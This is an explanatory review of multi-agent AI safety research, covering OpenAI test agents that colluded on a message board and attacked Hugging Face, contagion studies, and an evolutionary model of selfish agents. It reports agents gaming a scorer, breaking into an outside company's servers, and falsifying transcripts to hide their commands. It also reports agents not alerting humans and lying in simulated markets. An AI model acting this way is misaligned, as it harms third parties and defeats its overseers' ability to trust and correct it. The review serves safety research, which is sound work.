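*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that developers should have to show that several agents serve users better than one before they use several. This rule is sensible for one company building one service. It is less useful where people have conflicting interests, because a single agent would see everyone's private information and decide whose request comes first. Two firms bargaining over a contract, for example, would be unlikely to agree to share an agent. Paliskara and colleagues add that systems that form on their own won't necessarily have a team lead.

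In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. When the researchers reran the trades with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This raises a question of fairness, because a user with a weaker model may be unable to make up for it with better instructions.

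Paliskara and colleagues are turning 74 of their scenarios, all except those about software releases, into a public test called MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, so most researchers can't afford to run the test repeatedly.

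## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Unlike Anthropic, which put its agents into groups on purpose, OpenAI meant to keep apart the tens of thousands of agents it was testing in July 2026. But about 1,200 of them began to communicate on a message board that one of them had started. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed what the agents did from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI released its own technical report at the same time.

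### From an impossible task to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular flaw in a program to break into it. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents stuck on such a task often looked for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

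| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests after a security investigation |
| 8 July | Late in the evening, an agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July | Agents begin trying to get into Hugging Face |
| 11 July | The attack succeeds, and most agents on the board join it |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop running at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
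| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved, and says so publicly the next day |

Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had found a shortcut to the right answer for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer and fail them for cheating. They spent most of the next two days trying to learn about this scorer and how to fool it. Most of them turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find clues.

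As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have cheated successfully with the shortcut alone, so the attack harmed an outside company and gained them nothing. The attack was both collusion and collective misalignment, meaning an outcome that the agents' principal did not want.

### What travelled through the board

In network terms, the agents are the nodes and the board is a hub that connects them. Each post creates an edge from its writer to everyone who reads it. The network changes as agents read the board, alter their plans and post what they find. This loop reinforces itself because every useful finding gives other agents more reason to stay and contribute.

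The agents cooperated extensively. Some ran experiments for the group even though doing so would probably end their own chances of passing. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, and others urged it to sacrifice itself. It agreed, reasoning that its chances were probably close to nil already. Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades of favours and noticed no free-riding. The group hardly needed the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

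Agents also passed on their interpretations of the task. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and told it that the scorer was strict. The new agent accepted this and planned around it. It also noted that it did not need to inspect one piece of code because its "predecessor" had already done so.

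The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents had also read the paper that describes the test, so the mistake about the scorer did not come from the founder alone. But the assignments gave hundreds of agents organised work based on that shared misreading.

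Agents did correct some mistakes on the board. One agent predicted, on thin evidence, when the agents' computing environments would next reset, and others soon saw that the prediction was wrong. Agents could not test the belief about the scorer in the same way, because an agent shut down once it had submitted its answer and could not report whether the shortcut had worked.

### Why refusals did not stop the group

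Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues do not say how many agents voiced doubts, but in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts they found that agents often said they were doing something unintended and that these concerns rarely changed what they did. They describe one agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it did but kept going. A third noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

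Each agent that accepts this argument makes it more persuasive to the next, much as each agent that joins the majority lengthens the majority's list in De Marzo and colleagues' groups. An agent that refuses removes only itself from this feedback loop. If 500 agents decide independently and each has a 99% chance of refusing a step that helps the whole group, there is still a 99.3% chance that at least one takes it, and the others then get the result through the board.

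The agents had a way to restrain each other. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The veto worked only because the first agent asked and waited. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

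A single message to a person might have ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised the problem on the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that none would was about one in 1,100. Either the agents' chance of reporting was far below 1%, or they were so similar that they all failed to report for the same reasons. Giving agents a reporting channel and telling them about it would at least remove one of those reasons.

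People had also seen warning signs. OpenAI says a monitoring alert on 27 June led its staff to an earlier board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that held the earlier board, erasing the board's messages. Agents built a new board two days later.

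Erasing the board did not reset the group, although changing the list of opinions could do so in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments. The erasure probably failed because part of the tendency was in the model. Agents had begun using improvised boards in May, and the model's training overlapped with that period.

### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that this covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Many transcripts had small gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of some.

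The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it, although that model had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the agents were deliberately deceiving them. They also could not run the research model, and its training was outside their remit.

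The biggest obstacle to judging the group's influence is the lack of a comparison. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so Wijk and colleagues could follow how those agents behaved, but not how similar agents behaved without the board.

### Did the group make its members worse?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson suggests that the group made its members' individual failings worse. But Anderson also gives the main rival explanation, selection. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have collected badly behaved agents rather than created them.

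Selection clearly explains much of which agents used the board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of those tested.

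The board's early growth also suggests this. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted messages, but only 23 more joined them in the next three. An idea passing from agent to agent would normally spread faster as more agents picked it up. Many more agents appeared after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

Selection also changes the group's behaviour by keeping out dissenters. In a random group of 100 agents, perhaps six would have been the kind that ended up on the board, and the other 94 might have objected. The board had few agents like those 94.

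About 20% of the agents on the board were working on the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose quickly on 11 July to over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board. Selection does not explain this rise, because the same agents changed what they were doing within hours, so the news must have influenced them.

It is less clear that it changed their standards. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier list the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

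| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

Nobody checked these classifications carefully, and an agent may not write down everything that affects its choice. Still, they suggest that the board mostly gave willing agents an opportunity and only sometimes persuaded reluctant ones. The group could be harmful even if this is right. Wijk and colleagues think it reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

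To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards. It later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI might therefore have been able to remove most of the danger without changing anything about the group of agents.

OpenAI had also trained its models to work as subagents, which take on parts of a task from another agent. It believes this habit carried over to improvised channels, where nobody had authorised the agents giving orders. If so, selection and influence worked together, since the agents that found the board were also ready to accept assignments from agents they did not know. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated, in their case across separate test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute.

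An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give copies of one model the same impossible tasks and randomly assign them to work with no board, a board that carries only technical findings, or a board that also shows peers joining an attack. If the last two groups behaved alike, the peers' example would have had no effect. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model, so for now only it could arrange such a test.

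### Planting an idea in one agent

Experiments that start with ordinary agents avoid the selection problem. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. Six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an ideology, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI over people. The researchers had refined these instructions over many rounds to make them spread well. They counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

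The AI supremacy idea spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, and some dropped their assigned work to pursue it. It did not spread to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

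In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. If an infected agent passes the idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others on average. At p = 16%, that means at least seven meetings. Ideas spread much more easily on a message board, because a post with 500 readers can spread even if only 0.3% of them adopt the idea and repost it.

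Ideas also changed as they passed along the chain. A message about American dominance became a remark about the kind of computer system the agents ran on. The agents on OpenAI's message board could read the original posts, which would have protected findings and instructions from this drift.

The results are somewhat reassuring about ideologies but less so about the Hugging Face incident. A mind virus has to pull an agent away from its task, while the board offered agents help with their existing task, so a model that rejects a manifesto may still accept a tip on how to pass its test.

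Other studies suggest spread can be harder to block. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, biased one agent using text with no apparent connection to the bias, so a monitor looking for suspicious arguments would find little. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but did not disappear. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that ordinary agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour in social dilemma games, and that repeating their instructions often made this worse. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that misaligned agents passed their misalignment on to later sessions in every model tested.

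### The same model, alone and in an organisation

A group can also behave worse without anyone planting a bad idea. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team running the same model on the same twelve jobs. Ten were consulting projects based on real cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

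Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting projects, the teams scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but 78% of the gap remained with refusals excluded. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also found the teams' work less ethical.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore the wider consequences. Second, when an agent did object, the others ignored its emails and then stopped including it in later ones, which cut it off from the rest of the team while the work went on. For much the same reason, Hugging Face's attackers lost little when one agent refused, although that agent left by choice rather than being excluded.

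With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, teams scored almost as high on ethics as single agents in two of three settings. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The researchers found no consistent gap for the two GPT models they tested. Their study is better evidence than the incident that a group can make a model behave worse, because it compared the same model under both conditions. But the effect it shows comes from dividing up work and ignoring objections, not from agents converting one another, and it depends heavily on the model.

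### Preventing another such group

Anderson advises developers to run the monitor on a different model, ideally from another family, because copies of a model can go wrong together. Anderson adds that watching each agent separately is not enough, because hackers have already evaded monitoring by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

Anderson also expects groups that escape control to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a hard goal has more reason to recruit help. The incident supports only part of this. Agents looked for help when they were stuck, but the group never tried to do more than pass its tests.

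Agents that readily follow other agents can end up colluding, but training them to resist may make them harder to work with or correct. Anderson cites a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to protect the model from hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training, along with some business training, out of a later model.

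## An economy of AI farmers whose principles evolve

Anthropic could correct Claude's conduct in the business competition by training a later model differently, but nobody has that kind of control over an economy in which successful agents multiply. Such an economy ends up with the agents that grow fastest, and serving people may slow an agent's growth.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies this problem in an imaginary farming economy. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and it takes both to make beer. An AI agent runs each farm according to a *constitution*, a short list of written principles. Each round, a farm plants a crop, meets a random farm of the other kind and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer, and each farm divides its beer between humans, who drink it, and its own expansion. Farms that invest more in expansion win more of the new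 farms that open each round, and these inherit the constitution of the farm that won them.

The farms are the nodes, and each trade is an edge that lasts one round. The mix of constitutions changes through selection and as agents rewrite them. A farm that keeps more beer wins more new farms, which also keep more beer, so this loop reinforces selfishness. Humans can't interrupt it, because in this model they only receive beer. Only farms that refuse to trade with selfish ones can create a balancing loop. If that loop fails, the farms become collectively misaligned, meaning that their output as a group no longer goes where people want it to.

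### How generosity loses ground

Chassang first describes the economy with replicator dynamics, which let above-average types spread. Let μ(x) be the share of farms of type x and s(x) the fraction of beer that such a farm gives to humans. Let τ(x, x′) be 1 if types x and x′ agree to trade and 0 if either refuses. If all harvests are the same size, a type's *fitness* is the beer it has left for expansion:

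f(x, μ) = (1 − s(x)) × Σ μ(x′) τ(x, x′)

The sum runs over all the types the farm might meet. If f̄(μ) is the average fitness in the population, the share of type x changes at the rate

dμ(x)/dt = μ(x) × [f(x, μ) − f̄(μ)] / f̄(μ)

In one unit of time, as many farms close and reopen as there are in the population. Suppose 90% of farms give humans half their beer, 10% give nothing, and everybody trades with everybody. The generous farms have a fitness of 0.5, the selfish ones 1, and the average is 0.55. The selfish share then grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.45/0.55, or about 8 percentage points per unit of time. If selfish farms start at 1% of the population, they reach half of it in a little over five units.

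A population is an *evolutionarily stable equilibrium* if it returns to its original mix after any one new type enters in small enough numbers. It achieves *evolutionarily stable alignment* if humans also receive a positive amount of beer:

Σ Σ μ(x) μ(x′) s(x) τ(x, x′) > 0

This is a low standard, since a stable population that gave humans 1% of its beer would meet it. Plain altruists don't meet it however little they give, because a selfish newcomer always has more left to expand with.

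### Why a chain of enforcers unravels

Farms can fight back by refusing to trade with selfish farms. Chassang represents a constitution as a series of yes-or-no rules:

- Rule 0: share beer with humans.
- Rule 1: refuse farms that lack rule 0.
- Rule 2: refuse farms that lack rule 1.
- Each further rule refuses farms that lack the one before it.

However long the chain is, no farm checks whether others hold the last rule, so a farm that drops it loses no trades and may gain some. While every other farm complies, it gains nothing, and selection neither spreads nor removes the laxer farms. Their number can still drift upwards by chance. The population then doesn't return to its original mix, so it fails the test of stability. Once few farms hold the last rule, nobody enforces the rule before it, and the same thing happens to that rule.

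With only rules 0 and 1, a rare selfish farm makes beer only when it meets a farm that has dropped rule 1 and will trade with anybody, but it keeps all of that beer. If the other farms give away half of their beer, selfish farms start to gain once more than half the population has dropped rule 1. The public goods game with punishments had a similar weakness, since each agent was better off leaving the punishing to others.

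A population of entirely selfish farms, by contrast, is stable. A lone newcomer that shares with humans grows more slowly than its neighbours, and one that refuses selfish partners makes no beer.

### Enforcing the enforcement rule

The chain needs a last rule that covers itself. Chassang's *altruistic norm enforcer* shares with humans and trades only with farms that hold the full set of rules, including this trading rule. A farm that drops any rule therefore loses its trade with all the other farms.

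If newcomers of another type make up a share ε of the population, they can trade only with one another, so their fitness is at most ε. The enforcers' fitness is (1 − s)(1 − ε), and they push the newcomers out whenever

ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

With s = 0.5, the tipping point is one third. A population of norm enforcers recovers when invading selfish farms make up 30% of it, but not when they make up 35%. Its recovery from the smaller invasion satisfies the definition of evolutionarily stable alignment.

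The rule protects whatever the farms have in common, whether or not it is good for people. In one of Chassang's versions, enforcers refuse to trade with any farm that differs from them. By the same reasoning, a population whose members give nothing to humans and refuse to trade with anyone unlike themselves is also stable, and a lone altruist could not trade with anyone there. The outcome for humans therefore depends heavily on the starting constitutions.

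### Why repeated mutation wins

The stability test checks whether a population recovers from a single small invasion. Real populations are finite, and new variants keep appearing, so several unlikely events can together push a population past its tipping point. Chassang therefore uses *stochastic stability*. The method is to fix the population size, let every farm change type with a small probability, and find the share of time the population spends in each state over the very long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share stays positive as the probability of change shrinks to zero.

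Suppose there are only norm enforcers and selfish farms, N in total, and one farm is replaced at a time. When mutations are rare, one type or the other almost always has the whole population. The long-run result then depends on how often a single mutant takes over:

- One selfish farm takes over a population of enforcers with probability 1/(2 − s)^(N−1).
- One enforcer takes over a population of selfish farms with probability [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N−1).

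With s = 0.5 and N = 10, these probabilities are 2.6% and 0.005%. The enforcers hold off about 38 selfish mutants for each one that succeeds, while the selfish population holds off almost 20,000 enforcers. Both types do badly when they are rare and have few partners, and this disadvantage cancels out over a complete takeover. What remains is the beer that enforcers give away, which costs them a factor of 1 − s at each of N − 1 steps. The enforcers' share of the long run is therefore

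(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

For s = 0.5 and N = 10, (1 − s)^(N−1) is 1/512, so the enforcers' share is 1/513, or about 0.2%.

| Beer given to humans | Tipping point (share of selfish farms) | Enforcers' long-run share, 10 farms | Enforcers' long-run share, 100 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 48% | 27% |
| 10% | 47% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 25% | 43% | 7% | Practically 0 |
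| 50% | 33% | 0.2% | Practically 0 |

In a population of 100, even modest generosity eventually ends norm enforcement, but this can take an extremely long time. With 100 farms and s = 0.5, only about one selfish mutant in 270 quadrillion would take over a population of enforcers. If mutations were rare, norm enforcement would outlast any actual economy. Chassang uses the long-run result to help explain why alignment declined in simulations of 100 rounds, but the frequent rewriting in those simulations is a more likely reason.

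### Sharing only when enforcers are numerous

Norm enforcers are weakest when they are outnumbered, because they still give beer away and turn down most trades. Chassang's *pragmatic norm enforcers* avoid both problems by adjusting their behaviour to p, their share of the population. Below the lowest of three thresholds, they trade with everybody and give humans nothing. Above it, they trade only with one another. They begin sharing beer with humans at the middle threshold and reach the full amount s at the highest.

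Chassang proves that such a population, whatever its size, spends at least half of the long run with every farm a pragmatic enforcer if two conditions hold. Exclusion must not start until pragmatic enforcers are at least half of the population, and sharing must not start until p has reached both that threshold and 1/(2 − s).

With s = 0.5, the threshold in the second condition is two thirds. At that point, a pragmatic farm finds a willing partner two thirds of the time and would keep half its beer if it shared, which leaves one third for expansion. A selfish farm finds a partner one third of the time and keeps everything, which also leaves one third. From there on, the pragmatic farms can therefore share without falling behind.

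The guarantee of one half is cautious. With ten farms, s = 0.5, and the thresholds of 50%, 85% and 95% that Chassang uses in a numerical check, pragmatic farms have a long-run share of about 99%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers. A single pragmatic farm among nine selfish ones has a 14% chance of taking over, since it does exactly as well as they do until there are enough pragmatic farms. People get no beer until then. Pragmatic farms also have to know how common they are, which is much harder for real agents than for agents in a model.

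### What happened when language models ran the farms

Chassang then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna make the decisions on 100 farms for 100 rounds. Each farm had to find out which colours of seed grew best and could record what it learned only in its constitution, which held at most ten principles. Each round, 40 farms closed, and new ones opened with the constitutions of the farms that had invested most.

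All the farms in a run started with the same constitution. The altruists' version told them to return at least half their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. The altruistic enforcers' version also told them to refuse partners that did not commit to returning at least 40%. The norm enforcers' version added a rule against partners that were not selective themselves, "including a rule like this one". Chassang ran each version ten times.

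The pragmatic version was less harsh than the theory. It returned 50% when the partner promised to share and 30% otherwise. Farms learned what share of beer had gone to humans in the last round and applied all their trading restrictions only if that share was above 40%. Below that, they required only that a partner give humans something.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
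|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Harvests were nearly the same in all four economies, so the differences in beer come from refused trades. Norm enforcers, whose rule was stricter, produced 17% less beer than simple enforcers and gave humans practically the same amount. Pragmatic enforcers lost as many trades as norm enforcers but gave humans 25% more beer, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The best constitution gave humans only about half of the roughly 8,500 units they would have received if the altruists had kept to their original rule.

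The share given to humans declined over time with all four constitutions. From round 80 on, it averaged about 6% in the first three economies. Farms weakened their promises to humans, made them conditional, or replaced them with notes about seeds and growth, but they seldom became purely selfish. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, so enforcement continued to reduce trade after much of the generosity it was meant to protect had disappeared.

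The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. With GPT-5 mini, Chassang made only one run per constitution under each of two rewriting methods. The pragmatic version came first under both, but the simple enforcers did better than the norm enforcers under one of them. The evidence for the advantage of pragmatic enforcement is therefore fairly good, but weaker for the advantage of norm enforcement over simple enforcement.

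### Selection or forgetting?

It is less clear that selection caused the decline. Each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would overwrite one of its ten rule slots with a new rule based only on the farm's latest results. A given rule had a 2.5% chance of disappearing each round and an 8% chance of surviving all 100 rounds. Losing rules at this rate could produce much of the decline even if generous farms grew as fast as selfish ones.

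It could also explain some differences between constitutions. The altruists' constitution mentions returning beer to humans in one rule, both enforcer versions in two rules each, and the pragmatic version in three. A farm that had lost its main sharing rule might still have shared because another rule mentioned humans.

Giving new farms to random winners in one run would show how much happens without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind. Its twenty agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, differed only in their instructions, and answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents with rewritten copies of a profitable agent's instructions replaced those that went bankrupt.

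| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for each token written | 37% | 10% |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% |

The rise in the control group was not statistically significant across ten runs, but it suggests that a model's rewriting may by itself push a population in a certain direction. Both markets ended up significantly different from the control, so selection also had an effect. The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so none of them could have planned the outcome. In the second market, short answers were cheaper and accuracy fell along with length, although nobody had set out to reward wrong answers.

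This is good evidence that selection can change how a population of language models behaves within a few rounds. How much selection contributed on Chassang's farms is still unknown.

### When humans control the electricity

The model may be too pessimistic because humans have no power over the farms. *The Selfish Machine* argues that selfish traits need not win when people select the AI systems, because people can favour docile and obedient ones. On this view, the serious danger comes from AI systems that reproduce without supervision.

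Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to doubt that human control is enough. In their model economy, firms owned by people buy machines at market prices and decide how much electricity each one gets. Each machine's software determines how the machine uses its output, which goes first to making up to h copies of itself and then to goods for people. The best value of h is 1, where each machine replaces itself and the rest of its output goes to consumers.

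If buyers can tell exactly which software a machine runs, the efficient economy can be stable. The price of machines that copy themselves too much can fall to zero, so a firm that owns such a machine loses money on the extra copies and gives the machine less electricity. These machines then multiply no faster than the others.

Ely and Szentes next suppose that buyers see only a slightly inaccurate signal of how many copies a machine made. Here the signal is off by at most 0.1, and its errors follow a triangular distribution, so errors close to that limit are rare. If a machine makes 1.01 copies, its signal exceeds the normal range 0.5% of the time. Even if firms scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies on average, so it slowly takes over. If a machine makes 1.05 copies, its signal is out of range 12.5% of the time, so it leaves only 0.92 copies on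 average and dies out.

Some small excess always escapes in this way, however accurate the signal is. Ely and Szentes prove that with any noise of this kind, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Firms still control the electricity, but its price has fallen to zero and no single firm can change the outcome by withholding it.

The proof requires the likelihood of errors to fall smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would be out of range 5% of the time and leave only 0.96 copies on average, so firms could keep it out. The theorem also assumes that software errors can be arbitrarily small and that firms act only through the market. The model does not cover a government that inspects a sample of machines directly or bans machines from copying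 their own software.

The result still matters for the disagreement with *The Selfish Machine*, because selfish machines win in this economy even though people do the selecting. People select on what they can see, so human control protects them only to the extent that they can recognise a slightly misaligned system before it has spread.

### Can agents read one another's principles?

The farms face a similar problem. Norm enforcement works in theory because every farm can read every other farm's constitution and act on it without error. Suppose instead that enforcers notice a cheating farm with probability d. A newcomer that gives s′ instead of s then has a fitness of (1 − s′)(1 − d), compared with 1 − s for the enforcers, and it spreads if

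d < (s − s′)/(1 − s′)

If enforcers give half their beer, they have to catch at least half the encounters with farms that give nothing. They need to catch only 2% of encounters with a farm that gives 49%, but they may fail to do even that because the farm is so close to the norm. The simulated enforcers returned 50% but even accepted partners that promised only 40%, so a farm could cut its giving to 40% and have 20% more beer to expand with, without losing a trade.

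A constitution may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Chassang calls observability the most important of the model's strong assumptions and notes that, although Anthropic publishes many details of Claude's constitution, an outsider can't easily check that Claude applies it to every decision. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), people copy the AI set-ups of more successful peers. They tell each other which model they use and how well it does, but not the assistant's strategy, because that is "typically opaque even to the user deploying it". Selection can therefore favour a strategy that nobody has examined.

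Agents could instead judge each other by what they do. Chassang suggests this and also recommends training agents to recognise and report bad behaviour in others. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) shows what can go wrong, using simulations of marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, which made it misbehave more generally. Agents could report violations, and any report removed the accused agent.

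In the marketing and chatbot settings, the misaligned agents filed false reports against honest competitors, though nobody had trained them to, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because an overfishing rival actually hurt them. Systems were harder to abuse when they tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and increased the penalty for repeated false ones. The best of these removed good agents half as often as the simple system while removing as many bad ones.

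Refusing to trade is safer than removal in one respect, because a dishonest farm controls only its own trades. This protection disappears if farms rely on one another's reports to decide whom to refuse. The farms would then need a record of who had reported truthfully, and somebody to maintain it.

### Farms that don't need partners

Refusing to trade with a selfish farm doesn't work if the farm can produce enough without a partner. Suppose it could make a fraction v of the usual amount of beer alone. It keeps all of that, while an enforcer keeps a fraction 1 − s of the usual amount, so the selfish farm grows faster whenever v is above 1 − s. With s = 0.5, it needs to make only a little over half the usual amount. This threshold falls as enforcers become more generous.

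Chassang accepts that this kind of enforcement can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated. Production could stay dispersed even with only a few AI developers, because many separate agents can run on the same model and follow different principles. But if the agents all inherited the same weakness from that model, many could turn selfish at once and push the population past the tipping point. A population of 100 would then offer much less protection than the formulas suggest.

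The farms also meet at random, whereas agents in real markets tend to deal with the same partners repeatedly. Enforcers could therefore survive in clusters even if they were a minority overall, as cooperators did on a fixed grid. Selfish agents could also form their own cluster, where a boycott by everyone else would do them little harm.

### How often would real agents change?

Chassang chose the high rates of closure and rewriting to make evolution visible in affordable runs. Slower change would give enforcers more time to remove each deviant before the next one appeared. AI agents could also avoid changes entirely, because a computer can copy a constitution or a model file exactly.

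Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that without copying errors there is no variation and so no evolution. In experiments with tiny models that trained their own successors, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring inherited an exact copy of the instructions. Almost every error was fatal because it broke the program. Hintze also notes that selection tends to reduce mutation rates, and that a language model, unlike any organism, could reduce its own to zero. Large models that reproduce by teaching their successors are not yet practical, because each copy would take billions of tokens and days of computing.

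This kind of evolution is more likely to happen in the files where agents keep their instructions and memories than in the models themselves. Text is much easier to change than a model, and small changes to it rarely stop an agent from working. An agent with one fewer promise to humans, for example, still works perfectly well.

This also suggests a remedy that Chassang did not test. The farms had to keep their duties to humans in the same ten slots as their notes about seeds, so learning about seeds could push the duties out. A developer could put the duties in a separate file that agents can read but not edit. This would stop agents from forgetting their duties, but it would not stop selection, because an operator could still launch agents with a less generous file, which would grow faster.

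### How far the model fits the Hugging Face incident

Chassang sees similar dynamics in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Evolutionary models apply when agents affect one another, when their instructions change, and when success lets an agent spread its changed instructions. The agents on the message board clearly affected one another, and many came to see their task differently after reading it. Chassang cites the notes that the board's founder passed to a newcomer as an example of instructions spreading.

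The comparison works for the spread of ideas. One of the clearest cases is a technique that made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. It spread because it worked. Wijk and colleagues report that agents tested it, improved it and shared it on the board as a ready-made package, and that about 7% of the agents in their data set used it.

But unsuccessful ideas also spread, such as the mistaken belief in a strict scorer. OpenAI launched all the agents, and an agent that found a good trick did not get more copies of itself. The replicator equation assumes that success leads to reproduction, so it doesn't describe which agents were on the board.

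The incident also had no counterpart to norm enforcement. There is no sign that agents lost partners for joining the attack, and the group wanted its members to do useful work on it. Chassang acknowledges that the incident did not follow the model's exact mechanics and that the agents apparently made no full copies of themselves. The incident is therefore evidence that agents can pass on goals and techniques in writing, but not that misaligned agents outgrow aligned ones.

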